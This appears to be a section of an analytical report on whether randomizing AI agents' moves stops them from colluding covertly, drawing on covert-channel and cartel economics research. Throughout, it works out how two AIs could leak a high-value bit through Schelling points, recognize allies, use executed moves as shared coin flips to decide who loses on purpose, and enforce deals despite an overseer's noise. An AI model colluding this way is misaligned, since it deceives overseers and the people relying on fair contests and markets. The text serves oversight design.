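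The computer security paper *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) illustrates this weakness of capacity with a noiseless channel on which each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. The channel's capacity is zero because the rate keeps falling, but it delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 units of time. The paper proposes using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity to specify the message length, time and accuracy that an overseer will tolerate. For a contest, an overseer might require that no opponent can read a yes-or-no signal with more than 75 percent accuracy within ten moves. Randomized response at $\varepsilon=1$ would fail this test.

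### Recognizing teammates in a noisy tournament

A simple code can overcome some of this kind of noise. In *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) studied programs that played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each opponent. Programs chose to cooperate or defect in each round, and the tournament reversed one move in ten, which is equivalent to a 20 percent tremble when there are only two moves. Teammates used their opening moves to recognize one another. Most then let a chosen leader exploit them and defected against everyone else.

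With a plain three-move signal, two teammates recognized each other 53 percent of the time, because all six of their moves had to arrive intact. A 15-move code that could correct up to three errors raised the rate to 89 percent. The researchers entered teams in two tournaments with noise, in 2004 and 2005, and one of their programs won each time.

Noise even helped the team in some simulations against 18 standard opponents. A member of a three-player team won 36 percent of tournaments without noise and 86 percent when the tournament reversed one move in ten. Accidental defections broke up cooperation among the honest players faster than they stopped teammates from recognizing one another. An overseer who measures only how many bits an executor removes would miss this effect.

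The tournament was easier for senders than many contests would be. The researchers chose the code in advance, and signaling took 15 of the 200 moves, which left 185 to benefit from it. In a 40-move contest, the same code would take more than a third of the game. The prisoner's dilemma also rewards mutual cooperation, so the team's benefit from noise might not appear in a game of pure conflict.

### The strategic confinement argument

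In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that limiting how much information leaks does not necessarily limit the harm. He starts from a problem that Butler Lampson posed in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which must send its owner a bill without revealing any of the data. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. Lampson suggested that engineers remove such a channel if they can, and otherwise reduce its capacity as far as the system's usefulness allows.

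Reducing a covert channel's capacity works well against a program that leaks data indiscriminately, because a few random bits of a customer's file are rarely damaging. Schroeder de Witt considers the case where the program and its owner can both reason about what is valuable.

1. The two share background knowledge, including a sense of which facts stand out. Game theorists call an option that people pick because they expect others to pick it a Schelling point.
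2. Some short fact about the data does far more damage than the rest, such as whether a person will default on a loan.
3. Both can work out that this is the fact to leak, so they don't use any of the channel's capacity to agree on the subject.
4. The channel then has to carry only the answer, which may be a single bit.

In a contest, the AI corresponds to the service program, the opposing AI to the owner, and the executed moves to the bill. Suppose an AI negotiating the sale of a company can read a confidential file of a million bits, which shows that the company will run out of cash within a month. A 7-bit leak would be less than 0.001% of the file, but if it conveyed this fact, the buyer's AI could hold out for a much lower price.

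One objection is that this is only data compression, since the two AIs share a codebook in advance and information theory has always allowed for codebooks. Schroeder de Witt agrees that the capacity limit still holds, but he is concerned that the agents choose what the compressed message keeps based on the damage it will do. This distinction is sound, and engineers had already made part of it. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* separates systems that a small, fixed amount of information can compromise from those that only a fast, continuous leak can.

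The argument rests on reasoning, not on an experiment with moves, and it has a gap when applied to a contest, because a receiver who knows which fact matters still doesn't know which move means yes. The agents must also guess the same code, or learn one from experience while an executor is altering their moves. Schroeder de Witt cites early evidence that language models can settle on matching conventions without discussing them, though their success seems to depend on shared materials and repeated contact. Dineen and colleagues found that some frontier models formed a shared convention even though another model rewrote their messages from the first exchange onward, but their experiment used text, not moves.

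### When a limit on leakage does limit harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, a capacity limit supports a conclusion about harm only if the overseer can also establish at least one of three things:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The two agents lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

Randomizing moves does not make the sender less strategic. An overseer would have to examine the AI itself to establish that it is less strategic, and Schroeder de Witt doubts that anyone can fully certify a learned system. He adds that an overseer can't test an AI by posing as its ally once real allies can prove their identity to each other.

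Randomizing moves doesn't remove the knowledge that two AIs share. If they learned from similar data, they will still agree about which facts matter and which moves come first on a list. The executor can slow them down only if they need to build a code by trial and error. Using AIs from different developers might reduce what they share, but they would still know the same rules and see the same board.

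Noise can reduce the capacity below the entropy of the harmful fact, but this standard is hard to meet because that entropy is often small. A fact with even odds has 1 bit of entropy, and one with a prior probability of 1 percent has only 0.08 bits. Randomized response at $\varepsilon=0.4$ meets the 1-bit standard for one 40-move game, with a total capacity of 0.98 bits. A second game between the same AIs would push the total above 1 bit, so the overseer has to count every move made while the secret is still valuable. The leak can still do harm when the standard is met, since the receiver in that 40-move game guesses correctly 82 percent of the time.

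Random tie-breaking meets the standard for any fact the AI might try to signal, over any number of games, if the executor also overrules every move the AI submits from outside the near-tie set, but the overseer then loses the benefit of the AI's judgment.

*Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) describes *min-capacity*, a stricter measure of leakage that does limit what a receiver can gain. It covers the worst case over every prior belief and every way of scoring the receiver's gain, so it allows for a sender that picks the most valuable fact. For randomized response over four moves at $\varepsilon=1$, one executed move can multiply the receiver's expected gain by at most 1.9, if gains are never negative.

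Over 40 moves, these factors multiply to more than 100 billion, which provides no protection. To keep the factor for the whole game below 1.5, the executor could play the AI's intended move only 25.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if it ignored the AI. A guarantee this strong covers any secret, but it leaves the AI almost no influence on the game.

### Deadlines, doubt and costly signals

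These worst-case limits assume that a receiver can use whatever it learns. Often it can't, because the information is too uncertain to act on or arrives too late. In the Connect-4 contest, for example, information would have arrived too late once a program could no longer lose on purpose.

Recognition takes much longer when allies are rare. Suppose one opponent in 100 is an ally, and allies follow a secret sequence of choices among four good moves. A stranger matches each move by chance a quarter of the time. The table shows how often a receiver facing a real ally has enough evidence to think its opponent is more likely than not an ally.

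| Moves seen | 20 percent tremble | Randomized response, $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 99% | 19% |
| 40 | Over 99.9% | 56% |

If the receiver must decide by the tenth move, randomized response almost always prevents recognition, while the tremble usually does not. When helping a stranger by mistake would have very serious consequences, the receiver might need to be at least 90 percent sure before acting. Under randomized response, even ten matches out of ten would make it only 86 percent sure, so it should never act by the tenth move.

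This protection weakens when the same AIs meet repeatedly and remember earlier contests. After two 40-move contests, the 56 percent in the table rises to about 84 percent. An overseer can counter this by clearing the AI's memory between contests or changing its opponent. Neither is possible in a long negotiation, because the AI needs to know who the other side is and what it has already offered.

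A sender may accept a lower chance of winning to signal faster. Under the lenient form of random tie-breaking, a single request for the blunder E could identify an ally immediately, but it lowers the sender's chance of winning by 11.6 percentage points. That loss deters the sender only if it values the collusion less. A log of intended moves would expose the request, but this helps only if the overseer can respond before the receiver acts.

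Schroeder de Witt recommends designing systems so that any communication that survives can't cause unacceptable harm. In a contest, this means limiting what the receiver can do with a message. If the receiver's executor overrules every move outside the near-tie set, the receiver can't lose on purpose by playing obvious blunders, even if it is certain who its ally is. Similarly, a negotiator's overseer could set a lowest acceptable price that the AI can't change. Such limits also restrict the harm from agreements that need no message, which an executor can't prevent by reducing the channel's capacity.

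## How noise affects a cartel's ability to punish cheating

Two AIs may be able to make a deal using a message that survives randomization, but either can still break it. If both agree to hold back, each can usually gain by competing hard while the other keeps to the deal. A *cartel*, a group of competitors with such an agreement, therefore needs its members to notice cheating and punish it, as bidders did in the spectrum auctions by bidding for a rival's licenses. An executor that alters some moves makes this harder, because members may be unable to tell a betrayal from a random move.

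### A deal between two AIs

Suppose two AIs, A and B, play many rounds, and in every round each chooses to go easy on the other or compete. The table shows made-up payoffs in points, with A's listed first.

| | B goes easy | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| A goes easy | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A competes | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round both compete and get nothing. In a long series they can do better with a deal called *grim trigger*, where both go easy until somebody competes, and then both compete forever. Let $\delta$ be the chance of another round after each one. Cheating gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round, so the deal holds if $\delta$ is at least 1/3.

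If both sides have executors with a tremble rate of 20 percent and only two moves are available, each executor alters a share $e = 10$ percent of its AI's moves. Each AI sees the executed moves but not the move the other AI chose. Both moves are executed as chosen in only 81 percent of rounds, so the deal breaks down after about five rounds on average even if neither AI cheats.

To see whether the deal is still worth keeping, let $G$ be how much more an AI expects to earn over the rest of the series under a working deal than under permanent competition. If both intend to go easy, each earns $2(1-e)$ per round on average. If both intend to compete, each earns $2e$, because the executors sometimes make them go easy by accident. The deal survives a round with probability $(1-e)^2$, so

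$$G=2(1-2e)+\delta(1-e)^2G,\qquad G=\frac{2(1-2e)}{1-\delta(1-e)^2}.$$

Cheating now gains only $1-2e$ on average. It lowers the chance that the deal survives the round from $(1-e)^2$ to $e(1-e)$, a drop of $(1-e)(1-2e)$. An AI therefore has no reason to cheat if

$$1-2e\le\delta(1-e)(1-2e)\,G,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{1}{(1-e)(3-5e)} .$$

The AIs could also agree to compete for a few rounds after the deal breaks down and then return to it. The table shows the calculated results for both kinds of deal. Gains are per-round averages relative to permanent competition, with $\delta=0.95$, which means the game lasts 20 rounds on average.

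| Tremble rate | Lowest $\delta$ at which grim trigger holds | Gain under grim trigger | Shortest punishment that deters cheating | Gain with that punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 2.00 | 1 round | 2.00 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.98 | 1 round | 1.81 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.35 | 1 round | 1.36 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.11 | 4 rounds | 0.39 |
| 70% | None | None | None | None |

A moderate tremble rate leaves grim trigger workable but much less valuable. At 20 percent, the AIs need only slightly more patience than before, but they lose more than four-fifths of the gain. The altered moves directly cause 0.4 points of that loss, and mistaken punishments cause the rest.

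The AIs can recover most of this loss by being more forgiving. At a noise rate of 20 percent, a single round of competition deters cheating, and the AIs gain almost four times as much as they would under grim trigger. At 50 percent, they need longer punishments and keep about a fifth of what they would gain without noise. Above 62 percent, no length of punishment works, however patient the AIs are, because honest play triggers punishment almost as often as cheating does.

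These figures assume that neither AI knows which round will be the last. If both know, both will cheat in that round regardless of what happened earlier, so the threat of punishment can't deter cheating in the second-to-last round. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the deal fails from the start.

### Price wars that nobody caused

Economists have studied the same problem in markets. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that choose how much to produce and see only the market price. A low price may mean that a rival produced more than its share or that customers bought less. The firms restrict output as long as the price stays above an agreed level, and fight a temporary price war when it falls below that level.

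In equilibrium no firm cheats, so the firms know that weak demand causes every price war. They still have to fight, because if they accepted weak demand as an excuse, each could overproduce and blame the low price on demand. Two AIs whose moves are sometimes randomly changed during execution face the same problem, since an AI that forgave every apparent accident would encourage its partner to cheat.

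Michihiro Kandori proved in 1992 that, for a given degree of patience, making the public signal less precise never enlarges the range of outcomes that players can sustain, and can shrink it. One signal is less precise than another if adding noise to the second could produce the first. Moves executed at a tremble rate of 20 percent are therefore a less precise signal of intentions than moves executed at 5 percent. The theorem keeps the payoffs fixed, but a tremble also changes what happens in the game, so Kandori's result covers only the harm from lost information.

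A stronger result gives conditions under which noise ends collusion altogether. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, prove that two firms selling identical goods cannot collude if three things are true:

- Noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events.
- The firms can react to it quickly.
- The public signal depends only on total output and not on what each firm produced.

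When prices are noisy, quick reactions hurt a cartel, even though they let it punish cheating sooner. The shorter the period between decisions, the less evidence each decision rests on, and the more often the firms start price wars by mistake. With very short periods, these mistakes cancel the whole benefit of colluding. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested this with people in a laboratory market and found that the advantage of reacting quickly disappeared once prices were noisy.

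The cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid, faced the third condition. Sannikov and Skrzypacz recount that it first tried to maintain a target price, but when the price fell, members blamed one another and couldn't establish who had oversold. They solved the problem by having a trade association collect each company's output figures every month. A company that sold more than its share would have to buy lysine from those that had sold less.

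Two AIs in a contest see each other's executed moves directly, so they don't need a trade association. The third condition therefore fails, and an overseer can't rely on the impossibility theorem for protection. A market operator could get closer to the theorem's conditions by publishing only totals, but the organizer of a chess match can't withhold individual moves from the players.

### Making the offender pay

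The lysine cartel's rule also has the advantage that compensation mostly moves money from the offender to the victim, while a price war hurts everybody. Two AIs, A and B, can use a similar rule. If A's executed move breaks the deal and B's doesn't, A goes easy in the next round while B competes, and then both return to going easy. If a tremble prevents A's repayment, A tries again. If both break the deal in the same round, they ignore it.

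At a tremble rate of 20 percent and $\delta=0.95$, this rule gives neither AI a reason to cheat or to refuse repayment. The average gain is 1.47 points per round, compared with 1.36 for a one-round punishment and 1.6 if nobody ever had to be punished. For extremely patient AIs, the rule works up to a tremble rate of about 70 percent.

Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a general result of this kind in 1994. Roughly, if the public signals let players tell one player's cheating from another's, then players who are patient enough can get as close as they like to any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Executed moves meet this condition at every tremble rate below 100 percent, because each side's moves still depend a little on its intentions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that AIs will find such a deal, and at high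 tremble rates they might need an unrealistically long series.

Patience helps partly because it leaves time to collect evidence. The partner could count how often the deal is broken over 100 rounds and punish only if the count exceeds 20. With a tremble rate of 20 percent, an honest AI breaks the deal by accident about ten times in 100 rounds, and more than 20 times in fewer than one series out of 1,000, so it would almost never be punished by mistake. An AI that cheats in 20 of the rounds would exceed the limit about 97 percent of the time.

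This method has a weakness: the AI can keep count too. If it has only five breaks after 90 rounds, it can cheat in all ten remaining rounds without crossing the threshold. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that firms in their model would react to early results in the same way, which would make long reviews fail.

### Accidents that both sides can recognize

A tremble interferes with punishment only if the partner can't tell that it was a tremble. Suppose the executors announce every random draw. The AIs then ignore those moves and punish only deliberate breaks, so an honest AI never sets off a punishment. With grim trigger, the lowest workable $\delta$ becomes

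$$\delta\ge\frac{1}{3-2\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the tremble rate. At 20 percent this is 0.38, and the AIs get the full 1.6 points per round instead of 0.35. At 70 percent, where hidden trembles make the deal impossible, announced trembles let it hold for any $\delta$ above 0.63.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) analyzes a related case in which sellers may fail to notice a price cut but never suspect an honest seller, so collusion continues forever unless somebody cheats. With the payoffs used here, a seller that detects cheating with probability $\rho$ can deter it if $\delta$ is at least $1/(1+2\rho)$. Even a one-in-ten chance of detection is enough if $\delta$ is above 0.83. False alarms do more damage to a cartel than missed cheating because they destroy value when everybody is honest.

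A colluding partner can also dismiss a random move as an accident if the move would not have profited a cheater. If the AIs choose among ten prices, only two of which would profit a cheater, and 20 percent of moves are replaced with a random price, then a random move lands on one of those two only 4 percent of the time. Drawing only from moves that an independent evaluator rates highly avoids this problem, because those are mostly competitive moves, which the partner would take for cheating.

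An overseer who publishes the draws during the series to prove they were fair may undo this protection. Suppose the executors reveal their draws every ten rounds. At a tremble rate of 20 percent and $\delta=0.95$, an AI that cheats in all ten rounds gains about 6.4 points before its partner sees the draws, then loses about 19 if its partner competes from then on. The AIs can therefore enforce their deal without any false alarms. The same would be true if they could read the executors' log of intended moves.

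### Pricing algorithms in noisy markets

Experiments on noise and enforcement mostly use pricing algorithms, and the noise usually comes from customers. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues placed two Q-learning programs in a market like Green and Porter's. Q-learning uses trial and error to estimate how much each action will earn, now and later. Each program chose one of 15 output levels. Demand varied randomly, so a low price could result from either weak demand or a rival's overproduction.

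The researchers measured collusion by how much of the gap between competitive and fully collusive profits the programs captured. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

| What the programs could see | Steady demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs' past output | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Only the past price | 89.6% | 76.3% |

Random demand lowered the programs' share of the gap by 4.4 points when they could see each other's output and by 13.4 points when they couldn't. The difference of about 9 points is the effect of not knowing who or what caused a low price. When demand could vary by up to a sixth in either direction, this effect was about 18 points, but the programs still captured 72 percent of the gap.

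The programs learned price wars without instruction. When the price fell, whether from cheating or bad luck, they raised output and then gradually cut it again. Their collusion was partly specific to each pair. When the researchers matched trained programs with new partners, the share fell from 75 to about 40 percent, then climbed back above 60 percent within a few thousand rounds. Changing an AI's opponents may therefore disrupt collusion for a while, though language models may adapt much faster than these programs.

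Language models may be worse at punishing cheating than they appear. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, forced one agent to cheat in the copy, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. Only one of the nine untrained language models they tested in pricing punished the cheating, and most agents that wrote about price wars never carried them out. In a simulated trading market, the model Qwen3-8B responded to cheating when told to. But when it could see only the noisy total of everybody's orders, it raised false alarms and no longer reacted measurably to real cheating, which made cheating profitable.

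The same study found that noise can produce the results of a cartel without any enforcement. Q-learning programs in the trading market held back almost as much as a cartel would, closing 86 percent of the gap between competition and a cartel. Yet a program that cheated made money, and its rival never reacted. The programs had tried aggressive orders early on, lost money on some of them by chance, and stopped placing them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning firms can also settle permanently on high prices without necessarily learning to punish cheating. An executor that makes punishment unreliable would leave such prices in place.

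### Noise in the algorithms' own choices

In the experiments above, the noise came from customers or outside traders. In other work, the noise is in the actions themselves, where an executor would add it. Many learning programs choose what looks best most of the time and pick at random otherwise, which is the same rule as a uniform tremble. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites work by Abada and colleagues in which Q-learning programs did not collude when they made enough random choices.

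Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, prove a similar result for simpler programs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program knows only its own past choices and earnings. It doesn't even know that it has an opponent. The result depends on how the programs use chance:

- If both keep making random choices at a constant rate, they never learn to collude in the long run.
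- If the random choices die out over time, the programs sometimes learn to collude.
- If both use the same rule with no randomness at all, they always do.

Two programs that move in lockstep can come to favor the high price without any punishment. Each learns mostly from rounds in which both chose high or both chose low, so the high price looks better. Constant, independent noise breaks the lockstep. When the opponent's choice is independent of the program's own, the low price earns more on average, and the program eventually learns this.

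Douglas and colleagues also find that random tie-breaking does not prevent collusion between two identical, standard programs. Those programs break ties only when their own estimates are exactly equal, which matters mainly at the start. An executor that picks randomly among nearly tied moves on every turn adds far more randomness, so this finding is weak evidence of whether it would prevent collusion.

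*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) combines noisy demand with random changes to sellers' own prices. When sellers ignore their competitors' prices and keep experimenting at a steady rate, prices converge to the competitive level, but the experiments permanently lower the sellers' revenue. If the experiments fade too quickly, prices can settle at many levels, some close to collusive.

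These results are encouraging for an overseer, but they depend on the programs being shortsighted. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that a broad class of learning rules, those that learn to avoid actions that almost always did worse than some alternative, cannot collude in a standard pricing game, even without added noise. Q-learning falls outside this class because it can accept a lower payoff now to avoid a price war later, and Nisan and Zerah expect sufficiently clever agents to do the same. The worked example is a better guide to AIs that look ahead, and in that example a tremble rate of 20 percent left most of the gain from colluding intact.

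An overseer might do better to train the AI not to punish. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) tests a penalty on a program's reward, proportional to the difference between how the program acts after its rival cheats and how it acts after the rival cooperates. The penalty substantially reduced collusion in two simulated markets. But when the players are patient, a small difference can be enough to deter cheating. In the worked game without noise, at $\delta=0.95$, an AI could cancel its partner's gain from cheating once by competing in 1.8 percent more of the later rounds, a change too small for anyone to recognize as a price war.

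Replacing one of the colluding AIs with a simpler player can also weaken a cartel, mainly in large markets. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, consider $N$ sellers whose AIs maintain high prices through threats. If one seller with a typical profit switches to a rule that earns about as much over time as the best fixed price would, the average market price falls to at most $(1+\ln N)/N$ of the highest possible price. This limit is 33 percent with ten sellers but 85 percent with two, so the switch offers little help in a contest between two AIs. Even in large markets, prices can stay high if the remaining AIs know who switched and adjust.

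### When chance helps a cartel

Random events can also help a cartel if all its members see them. A cartel of bidders has to decide who wins each auction. If members can pay one another, the one who values the item most can win and compensate the rest. Preston McAfee and John McMillan showed in 1992 that a cartel without such payments can't use its members' private knowledge of the item's value. Under standard assumptions, the best it can do is have every interested member bid the lowest acceptable price, so the auctioneer has to choose the winner by lottery.

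For example, suppose two bidders value an item at amounts spread evenly and independently between $0 and $100, and the seller accepts any bid. If they compete, each makes an average profit of about $17 and the seller receives about $33. If both bid zero and a lottery picks the winner, each makes $25 on average and the seller gets nothing. With side payments each could make about $33, so the lottery gives them half of the possible gain without any communication during the auction.

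Randomizing the last few digits of each bid wouldn't prevent this. Both AIs would submit the lowest bid, the executors would add a small random amount to each, and the bid with the larger addition would win. This would pick the winner as fairly as the auctioneer's lottery. It would also remove the identical bids that might have made an investigator suspicious.

In other contests, the executed moves can serve as a shared coin flip. If A's executor picks at random among four equally good moves, both AIs see the result. They could have a convention that A loses the game on purpose after two of those moves and B after the other two. The random pick carries no message from A, so a leakage limit of zero bits doesn't prevent this. A shared coin flip also lets the AIs punish only some apparent breaks. At a tremble rate of 20 percent and $\delta=0.95$, a one-round punishment after 84 percent of apparent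 breaks is just enough to deter cheating, but this raises the average gain only from 1.36 to 1.39 points.

Market events that every firm can see don't cause false alarms, unlike the hidden shocks in Green and Porter's model. But high demand can still tempt firms to cheat, because a price cut would then win more sales. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), Q-learning programs were given the state of demand before setting prices. When the programs gave enough weight to future profits, they strongly tended to charge the same price whether demand was high or low, which makes any cut easy to spot.

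Shared randomness can raise prices even when the programs have no deal. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites a result by Lin and Sarıtaç that prices can rise above the competitive level when firms' random experiments are correlated. Douglas and colleagues similarly found that lockstep choices make high prices look profitable. The two sides' executors should draw independently for this reason too and, where the rules of the contest allow it, keep the draws hidden from both AIs.

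Hiding the random draws is impossible when the executed move reveals the result, as it does under random tie-breaking. The AIs can then use a draw as a coin toss to decide who loses the game, though they may not need one if they remember past games, since they can take turns losing. Clearing their memories after each game stops them from tracking turns but not from using the coin toss. It also removes the threat of punishment that supports the deal, because an AI that loses the toss and plays to win will later face an opponent that has forgotten the cheating.
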